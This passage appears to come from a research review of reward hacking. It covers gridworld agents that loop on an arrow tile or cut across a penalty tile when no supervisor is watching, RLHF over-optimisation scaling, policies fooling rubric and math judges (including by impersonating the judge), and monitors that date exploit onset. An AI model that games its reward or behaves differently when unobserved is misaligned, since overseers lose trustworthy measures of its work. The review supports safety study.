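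Other experiments varied capability without changing network size. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Testing more of the population in the epidemic simulator, which gave the agent better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly. These results suggest that capability matters even when parameter count is fixed, but these experiments also compare agents after training.

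Only one plot follows an agent over training steps. The agent plays Riverraid, where the true reward favours staying alive and moving smoothly, and it trains on the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but later the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising, so the agent learned something useful before it began to lose true reward. Because the plot covers one agent in one setting, it cannot show whether the turning point changes with the agent's size.

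In the size comparison, this proxy is one of the four for which true reward did not fall as networks grew. Both results can hold, because networks of every size may lose true reward late in training without larger ones losing more. A "no" in the table above therefore does not rule out gaming during a run.

Pan and colleagues seem to have added training time to the study late. The abstract of their 2021 workshop version lists model capacity, action resolution and observation noise as the capabilities they varied, and the 2022 abstract adds training time.

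For a given network size, Pan and colleagues also compared a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) from the first 1% of training with the checkpoint that had the highest proxy reward. They ran each 30 times and measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs. The correlation was usually lower in the trained agent but still positive. The highway merge with the average-speed proxy was the only case with a negative correlation. A proxy can therefore look reasonable when designers check it against the true reward and still lead to gaming. Two checkpoints are too few to show when the exploit or the intended skill first appeared.

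### Language models on a grid

A 2026 study comes closer to measuring how training progresses at several sizes. It uses environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent moves one cell at a time on a board of at most ten by ten cells. Each environment has a reward that the agent receives, which corresponds to the proxy reward, and a performance score that it never sees, which corresponds to the true reward.

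*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted these boards to text and used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters. The prompt showed the board and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Episodes lasted at most 50 moves. Two of the environments have flawed rewards.

Boat Race is a small version of CoastRunners. The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise and loses 1 point for every move. It can exploit this by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile. The true reward is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of counter-clockwise moves, so the exploit earns no true reward. Çağatan and Zhao found that models of all four sizes converged on the exploit. At 7B and 14B, proxy reward rose to about 22 while true reward ended near 0. Completing laps for the whole episode would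 have earned a true reward of about 50.

In Absent Supervisor, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The short path crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The agent receives this penalty only when a supervisor is present, in half of the episodes, but the true reward always includes it. The intended behaviour is to take the long path every time.

| Model | Proxy reward before training | Proxy reward after | True reward before training | True reward after |
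|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | −50.0 | far above true reward | −50.0 | about 0 |
| 3B | −47.2 | far above true reward, with more variation | −52.6 | about 0 |
| 7B | −50.0 | about 25 | −56.0 | about 10 |
| 14B | −62.5 | about 40 | −62.5 | about 25 |

The 7B results come from two of three runs because the third stalled. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14B runs in both environments at some point after step 100, before they converged.

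Training opened a wide gap between proxy reward and true reward at every model size. Average true reward still rose in both tasks, although Çağatan and Zhao write that training fails to improve it and can degrade it. In Absent Supervisor, true reward rose by about 50 points or more at every size. In Boat Race, where the untrained models mostly travelled the wrong way round the track, it rose from −23 to about 0 at 7B and from −29 to about 0 at 14B. The gap grew because proxy reward rose further, so these averages don't show true reward peaking and then declining.

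### Does initial competence cause the lock-in?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the gaming to what they call the model's initial competence. A language model can already read the board and head for the nearest reward, so it finds a rewarded strategy immediately. GRPO then reinforces that strategy before the model has tried a safer one. In their account, the exploit appears before the intended skill because the model starts out capable and then explores too little.

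One of their experiments fits this account. A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move made it explore more at first. The model still found the short path in Absent Supervisor and converged on it, but later than with the ordinary prompt. Other changes made no difference, including a longer record of past moves and a training method that gives credit to individual moves. A mild bonus for varied output did not stop the gaming either, and a strong one made the output incoherent.

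The scores before training make it hard to describe the 1.5B and 7B models as competent at Absent Supervisor from the start. Both models had an average proxy reward of exactly −50 in all five evaluation seeds, which is the score for making 50 moves without reaching the goal. Each seed covered only ten episodes, so this doesn't prove that the models could never reach it. A model that succeeds in 2% of episodes has a 36% chance of failing in all 50 episodes, and training samples far more episodes than that.

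A simpler explanation is that stepping back and forth in Boat Race earns the same reward as driving round the track, according to Leike and colleagues. Either way, the boat enters an arrow tile every second move, so it gains 3 points and loses 2 every two moves, for a total of about 25 points in 50 moves. The trained models' 22 points were already close to that maximum. Because the rewards are equal, GRPO would not have favoured a complete lap even if the models had sampled one. In the selection model, when rewards are equal, the more common behaviour tends to win, and a two-move loop is much easier to find by chance than a full lap.

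In Absent Supervisor the exploit pays more than the intended behaviour. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, reports that without a supervisor the short path earns a proxy reward of 47 and a true reward of 17, while the long path earns 41 on both. With a supervisor present, the short path earns 17 on both. Averaging over the two kinds of episode gives the expected result of each strategy:

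| Strategy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short path | 32 | 17 |
| Take the short path only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the long path | 41 | 41 |

An agent that explored perfectly and maximised its proxy reward would settle on the middle row. The gap comes from a flaw in the reward, so better exploration can't remove it.

The 14B model's true reward was about 25, more than the 17 an agent can earn by always taking the short path. If Gallego's values apply to these runs, the model must have found the long path and taken it in some episodes. The gap between its proxy and true reward was about 15 points, which matches crossing the tile in every unsupervised episode. Together, these figures suggest that the model usually took the long path under supervision and the short path otherwise, which conflicts with the claim that it locked into the exploit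 before it discovered the safe path. The gap at 7B was also about 15 points, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower at 14B. On these rounded figures, the larger model did the task better but exploited the missing supervisor just as often.

The training curves plot rewards, so they don't show the share of episodes in which the agent took each path. Proxy reward rose sharply early in training, as it would if the model found the short path at once, but reaching the goal by either path raises proxy reward. Çağatan and Zhao don't report when the exploit or the intended skill first appeared at any model size, so their study shows that gaming persists from 1.5B to 14B but not whether it starts sooner in larger models.

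Small networks without prior knowledge can also learn these exploits. Leike and colleagues trained networks that had two hidden layers of 100 units each and no knowledge of language. These networks took the short path when unsupervised and stepped back and forth in Boat Race. So not all control tasks have a size threshold like the one in highway merging.

A third environment, Island Navigation, provides a better case for initial competence. Its proxy and true reward are identical, and the agent must reach a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode. Untrained models averaged between −2 and −8 points, which suggests that they walked into the water within a few moves. Doing so loses fewer points than wandering for 50 moves, so GRPO reinforced it. Models up to 7B kept walking into the water, but one 14B run stopped and learned to reach the goal almost every time. The agent settled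 on an inferior strategy before finding a higher-reward one, but only because the models mistook the water for the goal.

Çağatan and Zhao also tested much larger models without training them on the boards. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, drove round the track and earned a true reward of 48. The Instruct version, which has the same number of parameters, scored −9, or 22 when the prompt told it to complete laps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 13 and in one episode ended up moving between two cells.

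In Absent Supervisor, by contrast, all the large models preferred the short path whether or not a supervisor was present, including the one that had driven proper laps in Boat Race. The prompts didn't mention rewards, so the models were probably taking the most direct route to the goal. To a model that can read the board, the obvious move is the exploit in Absent Supervisor but following the arrows, as intended, in Boat Race. Greater competence could therefore make the exploit more common at the start of training in Absent Supervisor and the intended skill more common at the start in Boat Race.

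## Learned reward models: policy size and the point of over-optimisation

In the traffic and gridworld experiments, researchers wrote the flawed rewards by hand. Developers of chat models can't write a formula for a good answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) they train a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network learns to predict their preferences, and the network's score becomes the proxy reward. A reward model can be wrong in many small ways at once, so there is often no single exploit to count. Researchers instead look for the point in training where the true reward peaks, and they call training past it over-optimisation.

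Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of where this peak lies and how it moves with the size of the reward model.

### A large reward model in place of human judges

Finding the peak requires true rewards for many answers, and collecting that many human ratings is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6B reward model, trained earlier on human preferences, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Each smaller model supplied a proxy reward, and the 6B model supplied the true reward. This set-up does not capture any difference between the 6B model's scores and what people want.

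They optimised against the proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and selects whichever of its n answers the reward model scores highest. The second was ordinary reinforcement learning, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and the top-scoring answer out of 30,000 for this one had a true reward of 0.55. Averaged over many questions, the true reward rises smoothly and then falls as the number of answers grows.

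### Where the curves turn

Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and let R be the gain in true reward since the start. The fitted curves are

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where log is the natural logarithm and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α sets how fast the true reward improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down as the policy moves away. The best-of-n formula passed a real test: the researchers chose it using values of n up to 1,000 and then checked it on values up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

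The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

The table works this through for invented constants, with α = 1 throughout.

| Method | β | d at the peak | KL distance at the peak | Gain in true reward at the peak | KL distance at which the gain is back to zero |
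|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |

The last two rows show the effect of a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the reward model grows, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, while in reinforcement learning α hardly changes. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a modest fall in β moves the peak to a much larger KL distance. Here, a fall of a fifth multiplies that distance by 2.7.

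More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much KL distance a given amount of data can support. In their model the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

σ √(min{K, log M}),

where K is the KL distance allowed, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data therefore extends the useful KL distance by only about 2.3. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70B model supplying the true reward and proxies of 0.6B to 4B.

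### Two policy sizes

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same reward model of 12 million parameters. The 6B policy started with a higher true reward and gained less before its peak. True reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same too, although the researchers had thought a larger policy might over-optimise substantially faster. They got similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3B reward model.

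In the fitted curves, the gain shrinks without moving the peak when α and β fall by the same factor. If both are halved, the peak is half as high, but its position, given by α/2β or exp(α/β − 1), depends only on their ratio and doesn't change. The formula from Aouad and colleagues provides one possible explanation. If a larger policy's answers vary less in quality, σ is smaller and there is less to gain, but the useful KL distance is unchanged. This is speculative, since their experiments used a single 4B policy. Gao and colleagues instead hypothesise that a larger policy imitates the human demonstrations more accurately and so starts higher, without optimising any harder against the reward model.

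In best-of-n sampling, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n for any policy, so two policies that peak at the same KL distance also peak at the same n. In reinforcement learning they can peak at different steps, because policies can move at different speeds. In these experiments KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose both policies peak at d = 4.5 and, using invented speeds, d rises by 0.030 per step in the small policy and 0.024 in the large one. The small policy then peaks at step 150 and the large one at about step 188. In the experiments the 6B policy was also the slower one, so the result counts against the claim that larger models game their reward at an earlier step.

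This is weak evidence, though. Comparing two sizes a factor of five apart can rule out a large effect within that range and setting, but it can't show whether the trend bends or whether there is a threshold above or below both sizes, like the one at which the simulated cars began to stop on the ramp. Gao and colleagues list the use of only two sizes among their limitations. They also warn that their curves may break down for policies capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model, though they thought their own policies were not.

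*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) still cites the finding to justify its choice of policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the main curves with openly available models, but it varied the reward model and its data, not the policy.

### When the policy is its own reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a strong effect of size that runs against the claim about scale. They studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which skip the separate reward model. DPO takes a fixed set of ranked answer pairs and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The trained policy then contains an implicit reward, which scores an answer in proportion to log(π/π₀), where π is the trained policy's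 probability of giving that answer and π₀ is the starting model's.

The researchers trained Pythia models (an open family built for studying scale) with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three such methods and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. They measured true reward as the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones. Under the same constraints, the 1B model moved much further from its starting point in KL distance than the larger models did, performed worse and showed signs of over-optimisation almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with one of the methods.

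The two experiments changed different things, so this result need not contradict the finding that policy size makes no difference. In DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and a larger reward model delays the peak, which may entirely explain the 6.9B model's advantage. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of an answer predicted its implicit reward far better in the 1B model than in the larger ones, which suggests that the smallest model had learned a cruder idea of a good summary.

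The results on timing are less clear. At all three sizes, many runs did best within the first quarter of a pass through the data, or about 180 steps. Each run had only a few checkpoints, so a peak at step 30 would look much the same as a peak at step 150. The training also involved no rollouts, so the policy could not discover an exploit by trying it.

The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. A rise followed by a fall therefore has better support than either exact formula.

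### Later tests with more policy sizes

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found that larger policies gain less, this time at much larger model sizes. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, they trained policies of 9B to 200B parameters against a fixed 32B reward model. The average gain on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The paper doesn't report when performance peaked at each size.

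Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used the same three Pythia sizes and the same summarising task as Rafailov and colleagues, but with a separate reward model and fresh rollouts. In their main experiments they replaced the usual KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. At a learning rate of one millionth, models of all three sizes quickly over-optimised. Lowering the rate to a tenth of that stabilised training for the 1B and 6.9B models, but the 2.8B model still over-optimised, even when they halved the rate again. The middle size may have done worst by chance, since they ran each setting only once, but the results show no steady trend with size in either direction.

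The best evidence that the true reward starts to fall sooner with larger policies comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). Its design resembles that of Gao and colleagues. A 32B model trained on Reddit votes supplied the true reward for short stories. The proxies were smaller language models trained on the 32B model's labels to pick the better of two stories. The policy wrote new pairs of stories throughout training and learned from the proxy's choices through DPO. The researchers measured the true reward every 10 steps for about 460 steps, at four policy sizes.

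| Policy size | True-reward peak with a 4B judge that reasons before its verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | near the end of the run |
| 1.7B | near the end of the run |
| 4B | about step 320 |
| 8B | about step 130 |

The 8B policy also reached the highest peak of the four, so it improved more before it declined. Even if each of its steps used twice as much compute as a step of the 4B policy, it would still have peaked after less compute. The two smallest policies may not have peaked, since a maximum near the end of a run can mean that the true reward was still rising.

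The later decline was large in the 4B policy. The researchers measured quality with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its true-reward rating fell from 803 to 501. That 302-point drop means the 32B model would rate a story from step 320 above one from step 460 about 85% of the time.

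But the pattern depended on the judge. With a 4B judge that gave verdicts without reasoning first, the 4B policy peaked at step 420 and the 8B policy at step 450, both near the end of training. A large policy therefore doesn't peak early against every reward model of a given size. A more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a later peak either, because the reasoning judge agreed with the 32B model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories.

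The 8B policy was twice the size of its judge, but that size difference is not a sufficient explanation either. In the earlier two-size comparison, both policies were at least a hundred times larger than the 12-million-parameter reward model, yet they peaked at about the same KL distance.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say that their curves don't identify the cause. Each curve comes from a single run. The curves for all four policies may also turn down at the same KL distance, with the 8B policy reaching it in fewer steps. That would reconcile their result with the earlier one, but their surviving KL records are too unreliable to check this.

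The learning rate could produce such a difference in speed, because Raychev and colleagues used the same rate for every policy. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tuned DPO on models from the same Qwen3 family and found that the best learning rate rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fell steadily up to 14B. A rate that suits a 1.7B policy may therefore be too high for an 8B one, which could pass its peak early because of the training settings rather than because it was better at finding exploits. However, Mahadik and colleagues trained on fixed answer pairs and found that good settings didn't carry over from one dataset to another, so their results can't show what the right rate for the story-writing policies would have been.

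## Language-model judges: exploitation at 7B, 14B and 32B

A judge that compares two stories gives only one verdict per pair, so when the true reward falls, it is hard to tell what misled the judge. Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. The judge ticks the criteria that the answer meets, and the proxy reward is the ticked criteria's share of the total weight. A better judge can check each tick, so researchers can count undeserved credit as training proceeds.

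Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models at three sizes (7B, 14B and 32B) with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, and its unanimous verdicts served as the true reward. On medical answers from the untrained 7B policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

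### Counting undeserved credit

Every 25 steps, the researchers compared the policy's answers to 300 test questions with its answers at the previous checkpoint. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited, and defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

Suppose that the rubric for a question about a painkiller has these four criteria, with invented weights and verdicts:

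| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the main side effect | 5 | not met | met | all accept |
| Explains why older patients need a lower dose | 3 | not met | met | all reject |
| Lists three drugs to avoid | 2 | not met | met | two of three reject |
| States the maximum daily dose | 4 | met | met | all reject |

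The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the second, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The split verdict on the third does not count against the policy, which makes the measure conservative. The fourth is excluded because the judge had already credited it at step 100. Unlike an exploit rate, the exploitation rate counts only credit the policy has gained since the last checkpoint.

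The rate can rise simply because real improvement slows. If a policy gains 60 points of deserved credit and 40 of undeserved credit in one window, then 20 and 37 in a later one, the rate rises from 40% to 65% even though the gain in undeserved credit is slightly smaller.

With the weak judge, the 7B policy's exploitation rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The proxy reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the true reward improved much less and levelled off. With the strong judge, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Overall, the weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong judge.

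Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of these mistakes, they credited an answer that met only part of a compound requirement, and in 35% they credited a point that the answer only implied or did not support as required. In the rest, they accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. These proportions barely changed during training. The policy produced more and more of the kinds of answer that the judge had marked too generously from the beginning, and apparently did not discover one new exploit at an identifiable step.

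The panel is made of language models, like the judges it checks, and can be wrong too. But the decline also appears on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that uses rubrics written by doctors. Between steps 200 and 450, the policy trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

### The same judge against three policy sizes

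Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge at 14B and 32B. They kept the questions, the panel and the training settings the same, but the larger models trained for fewer steps.

| Policy | Exploitation rate in the first window | Rise by the last checkpoint | True-reward peak | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39% | about 25 points | step 250 | step 475 |
| 14B | about 39% | about 25 points | step 200 | step 450 |
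| 32B | about 39% | about 25 points | step 400 | step 400 |

Model size had no visible effect on the exploitation rate. By the first measurement, almost 40% of new credit was already undeserved at all three sizes, so any threshold below that level would place the start of exploitation in the first window for every model.

All three policies reached about the same proxy reward, but the larger ones reached a higher true reward, so their final gap between the two was smaller. With this judge, greater capability didn't mean more gaming overall, even though the undeserved share of new gains in proxy reward rose just as much for them.

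The timing of the true-reward peaks doesn't follow model size either. The 14B model peaked 50 steps before the 7B model, but the 32B model scored highest at its last checkpoint and might have kept improving. If larger policies over-optimised sooner, as the 8B story-writing policy did with one of its judges, the 32B model should have peaked first.

The timing of the peaks is imprecise. In a separate listing, the 7B model's true reward is 0.3789 at step 250, 0.3693 at step 300 and 0.3792 at step 350. The first and last values differ by only 0.0003, so a tiny change could move the peak by 100 steps, twice the distance between the 7B and 14B peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each size only once and, as in the story-writing experiment, used the same learning rate for all sizes.

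Even the 14B model peaked later than the 7B model when measured in compute. The 7B run used 16 processors for about a day and a half, the 14B run used 16 for two and a half days, and the 32B run used 32 for four days. If every step within a run took the same amount of compute, the 7B, 14B and 32B models peaked after roughly 13, 18 and 128 processor-days.

### Onset dates for two small policies

A direct comparison of onset at different sizes exists only for much smaller models. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on grade-school math problems. The judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and had to decide whether the solution's final answer was right. Typical exploits were fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31, and a 7B judge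 accepted the solution.

Judges accept some wrong answers even before training, so Wang measured how much worse this became. If f₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start and f the share it accepts later, the fooled fraction is

(f − f₀) / (1 − f₀).

If a judge goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to 60%, its fooled fraction is 0.5. Exploit onset is the first step at which this fraction reaches a threshold and stays there for two successive five-step windows. The table gives onsets at two thresholds, averaged over two to four runs per combination.

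| Judge | Threshold 0.3: 0.5B policy | Threshold 0.3: 1.5B policy | Threshold 0.5: 0.5B policy | Threshold 0.5: 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | step 14 | step 17 | step 19 | step 21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | step 17 | step 23 | step 26 | step 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | step 19 | step 34 | step 39 | step 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | step 49 | step 45 | step 192 | step 90 |

With three of the four judges, the larger policy reached both thresholds later. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. The best-supported difference is at the lower threshold with the Qwen 3B judge, where the larger policy took about 30% more steps.

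The results with the 7B judge seem to show the opposite, though at the lower threshold the two policies are almost level. The difference is large at the 0.5 threshold, but the fooled fraction levelled off at about 0.4 with both policies, so random variation largely determined which runs crossed that threshold. Three of the four runs with the 0.5B policy never did, and the figure of 192 steps is a statistical estimate that allows for them. A researcher who had used only this judge and the 0.5 threshold would have concluded that tripling the policy's size halves the time to onset.

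The choice of judge mattered more than the size of the policy. The 0.5B policy reached the lower threshold 35 steps later with the Qwen 7B judge than with the 1.5B one, while the largest gap between the two policies under the same judge was about 16 steps. Size alone doesn't determine a judge's quality, though. With the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction levelled off at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 for three judges of 7B to 8B from different families.

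Neither policy became detectably better at new problems while it learned to fool its judge. When Wang rewarded the 1.5B policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. That policy was therefore able to improve, but under the judge's reward it learned the exploit first. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so these runs can't show whether the order differs between the two sizes.

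### Finding an exploit and amplifying it

The judges in these experiments had many weaknesses at once. To find out why some exploits appear earlier than others, Wang and colleagues planted one known weakness at a time. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

proxy reward = clean score + α × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and α is usually 0.5. The clean score serves as the true reward. The features were particular wordings (such as "feel free" at the end of a medical answer), a warm tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. The policy was a 4B Qwen3 model, trained either to follow instructions or to answer health questions.

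Six of the eight combinations produced gaming. In the next table, onset is the step that most of the twelve threshold pairs in their definition give.

| Planted feature | Task | Exploit onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Health | step 68 | 1.02 |
| Wording | Health | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Wording | Instructions | step 116 | 1.09 |
| Format | Instructions | step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | step 460 | 0.57 |
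| Self-praise | Instructions | step 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any gaming. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a bad one. If 10 of 100 good answers and 17 of 100 bad answers contain self-praise, the odds are 10/90 and 17/83, and the odds ratio is about 0.54. A value below 1 means the feature is more common in bad answers than in good ones.

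Policies generally exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, ordinary training on the task reinforces it too. When a feature accompanies bad answers, their lower clean scores offset some of its bonus, so the policy takes longer to learn that the feature raises its reward.

The pattern rests on six runs, and the two slowest both involve self-praise, which might be slow for some other reason. Wang and colleagues report that features with lower odds ratios consistently took longer to find when they varied the size of the bonus, but some of their results contradict this. With α at 0.3, the format feature had a higher odds ratio than the wording feature on health questions (0.88 against 0.79) but appeared much later, at step 316 against step 133. The same reversal occurred with α at 1.0.

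Starting frequency is an obvious alternative explanation. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain why two combinations never produced gaming, a warm tone in instruction-following and a fixed format in health answers. Lyu and colleagues found that the product of starting frequency and acceptance by the judge predicted both when an exploit took hold and which exploit came first. In their runs, exploits took hold only on hard problems, where few answers earn any reward and an accepted exploit therefore scores higher than most of its group. A larger policy that solves more of the problems would produce fewer such groups, which could delay its gaming.

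Once a policy has found an exploit, other factors affect how fast it spreads. On health questions, the favoured wording went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. The three-part format took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Measured in log-odds, which rise steadily in the simple selection model, the format spread roughly 25 times more slowly than the wording.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. When they asked the untrained policy directly for each feature, it produced the wording every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time. The effect of changing the bonus, α, supports the distinction between finding an exploit and amplifying it. With α raised from 0.3 to 1.0, the wording exploit started at step 70 instead of step 133, but the format still took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

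This suggests that scale could speed up gaming, because a larger model that produced the format reliably might amplify that exploit faster. It would then cross a high threshold sooner, even if it found the exploit at the same step as a smaller one. Extra capability would add little for simple wordings, which the 4B model already produced without fail. This remains a prediction, since CHERRL has so far used only one policy size.

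Exploitation that began earlier was not more harmful. On the health benchmark, the model that learned self-praise from step 460 fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the model that had exploited a warm tone since step 68 finished at 43.2. In the instruction-following runs, self-praise also appeared last and did the most damage.

### Persuasion carries over from question to question

A policy also games a judge sooner if a trick learned on one question works on the next. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found evidence that tricks do carry over in this way, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) The paper is mainly about training in which a critic argues against each solution, but the relevant runs had no critic. In those runs, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style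 mathematics problems. The reward came from either a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, or a program that checked the final answer.

With the judge, accuracy on new problems rose to about 73% and then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained commentary in which the policy impersonated the judge or an imaginary opponent. The policy can add such commentary to its solution to almost any problem.

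Kenton and colleagues then repeated both kinds of training on a random fifth of the problems. With the answer-checking program, the reward on training problems rose faster than before but the reward on new problems ended up lower, because the policy had learned things specific to the training problems. With the judge, the gap between training and new problems also widened, but much less. The researchers conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics correctly. They explain that a judge's errors are similar from one question to the next, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some questions. If that is right, a small or repetitive set of questions would slow the skill's growth more than the exploit's.

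The evidence is indirect, because a judge's reward reflects both real skill and persuasion. Even without any exploit, a judge's averaged votes might differ less between practised and new problems than a strict check of the final answer would. Kenton and colleagues write in their main discussion that they don't yet understand the difference. They compared only one policy size, so it is unknown whether larger models narrow the difference by generalising mathematical skill better.

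### Finding the turning point without a better judge

Mahmoud and colleagues could locate the true-reward peak because they had a panel of stronger judges. Developers training the most capable models may have no stronger judge, and two of these projects tested substitutes.

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads training logs containing the prompts, rubrics, answers, step numbers and total scores, but not the separate clean scores. The agent compares early and late answers, identifies a possible exploit, measures how common it is at different checkpoints and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version's estimates differed from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps across the six runs, and most of that error came from the slowly spreading format exploit. Simpler monitors that assessed sampled checkpoints one at a time raised no alarm in three of the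 six runs.

The agent cost about five cents per run, but in these tests it worked on finished logs, so it dated the gaming only after each run had ended. Its false-alarm rate is unknown because all six runs contained an exploit.

The substitute that Mahmoud and colleagues propose, the self-internalisation gap, uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the test questions with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

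gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The gap is normally negative, because the answers were written with the rubric in view. Suppose the two averages are −1.4 and −0.9, which makes the gap −0.5. If training moves the first average to −1.2 while the second stays put, the gap narrows to −0.3. The policy's ordinary behaviour has come closer to how it answers when it knows the criteria.

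This is a useful target because the policy answers much better when it can see the rubric. Even before training, the 7B model's true reward on medical questions was 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The gap should narrow as long as training teaches the policy to meet the criteria, then stop narrowing or widen again when training starts to teach it what merely satisfies the weak judge. In the four main runs, the gap and the true reward had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 over training.

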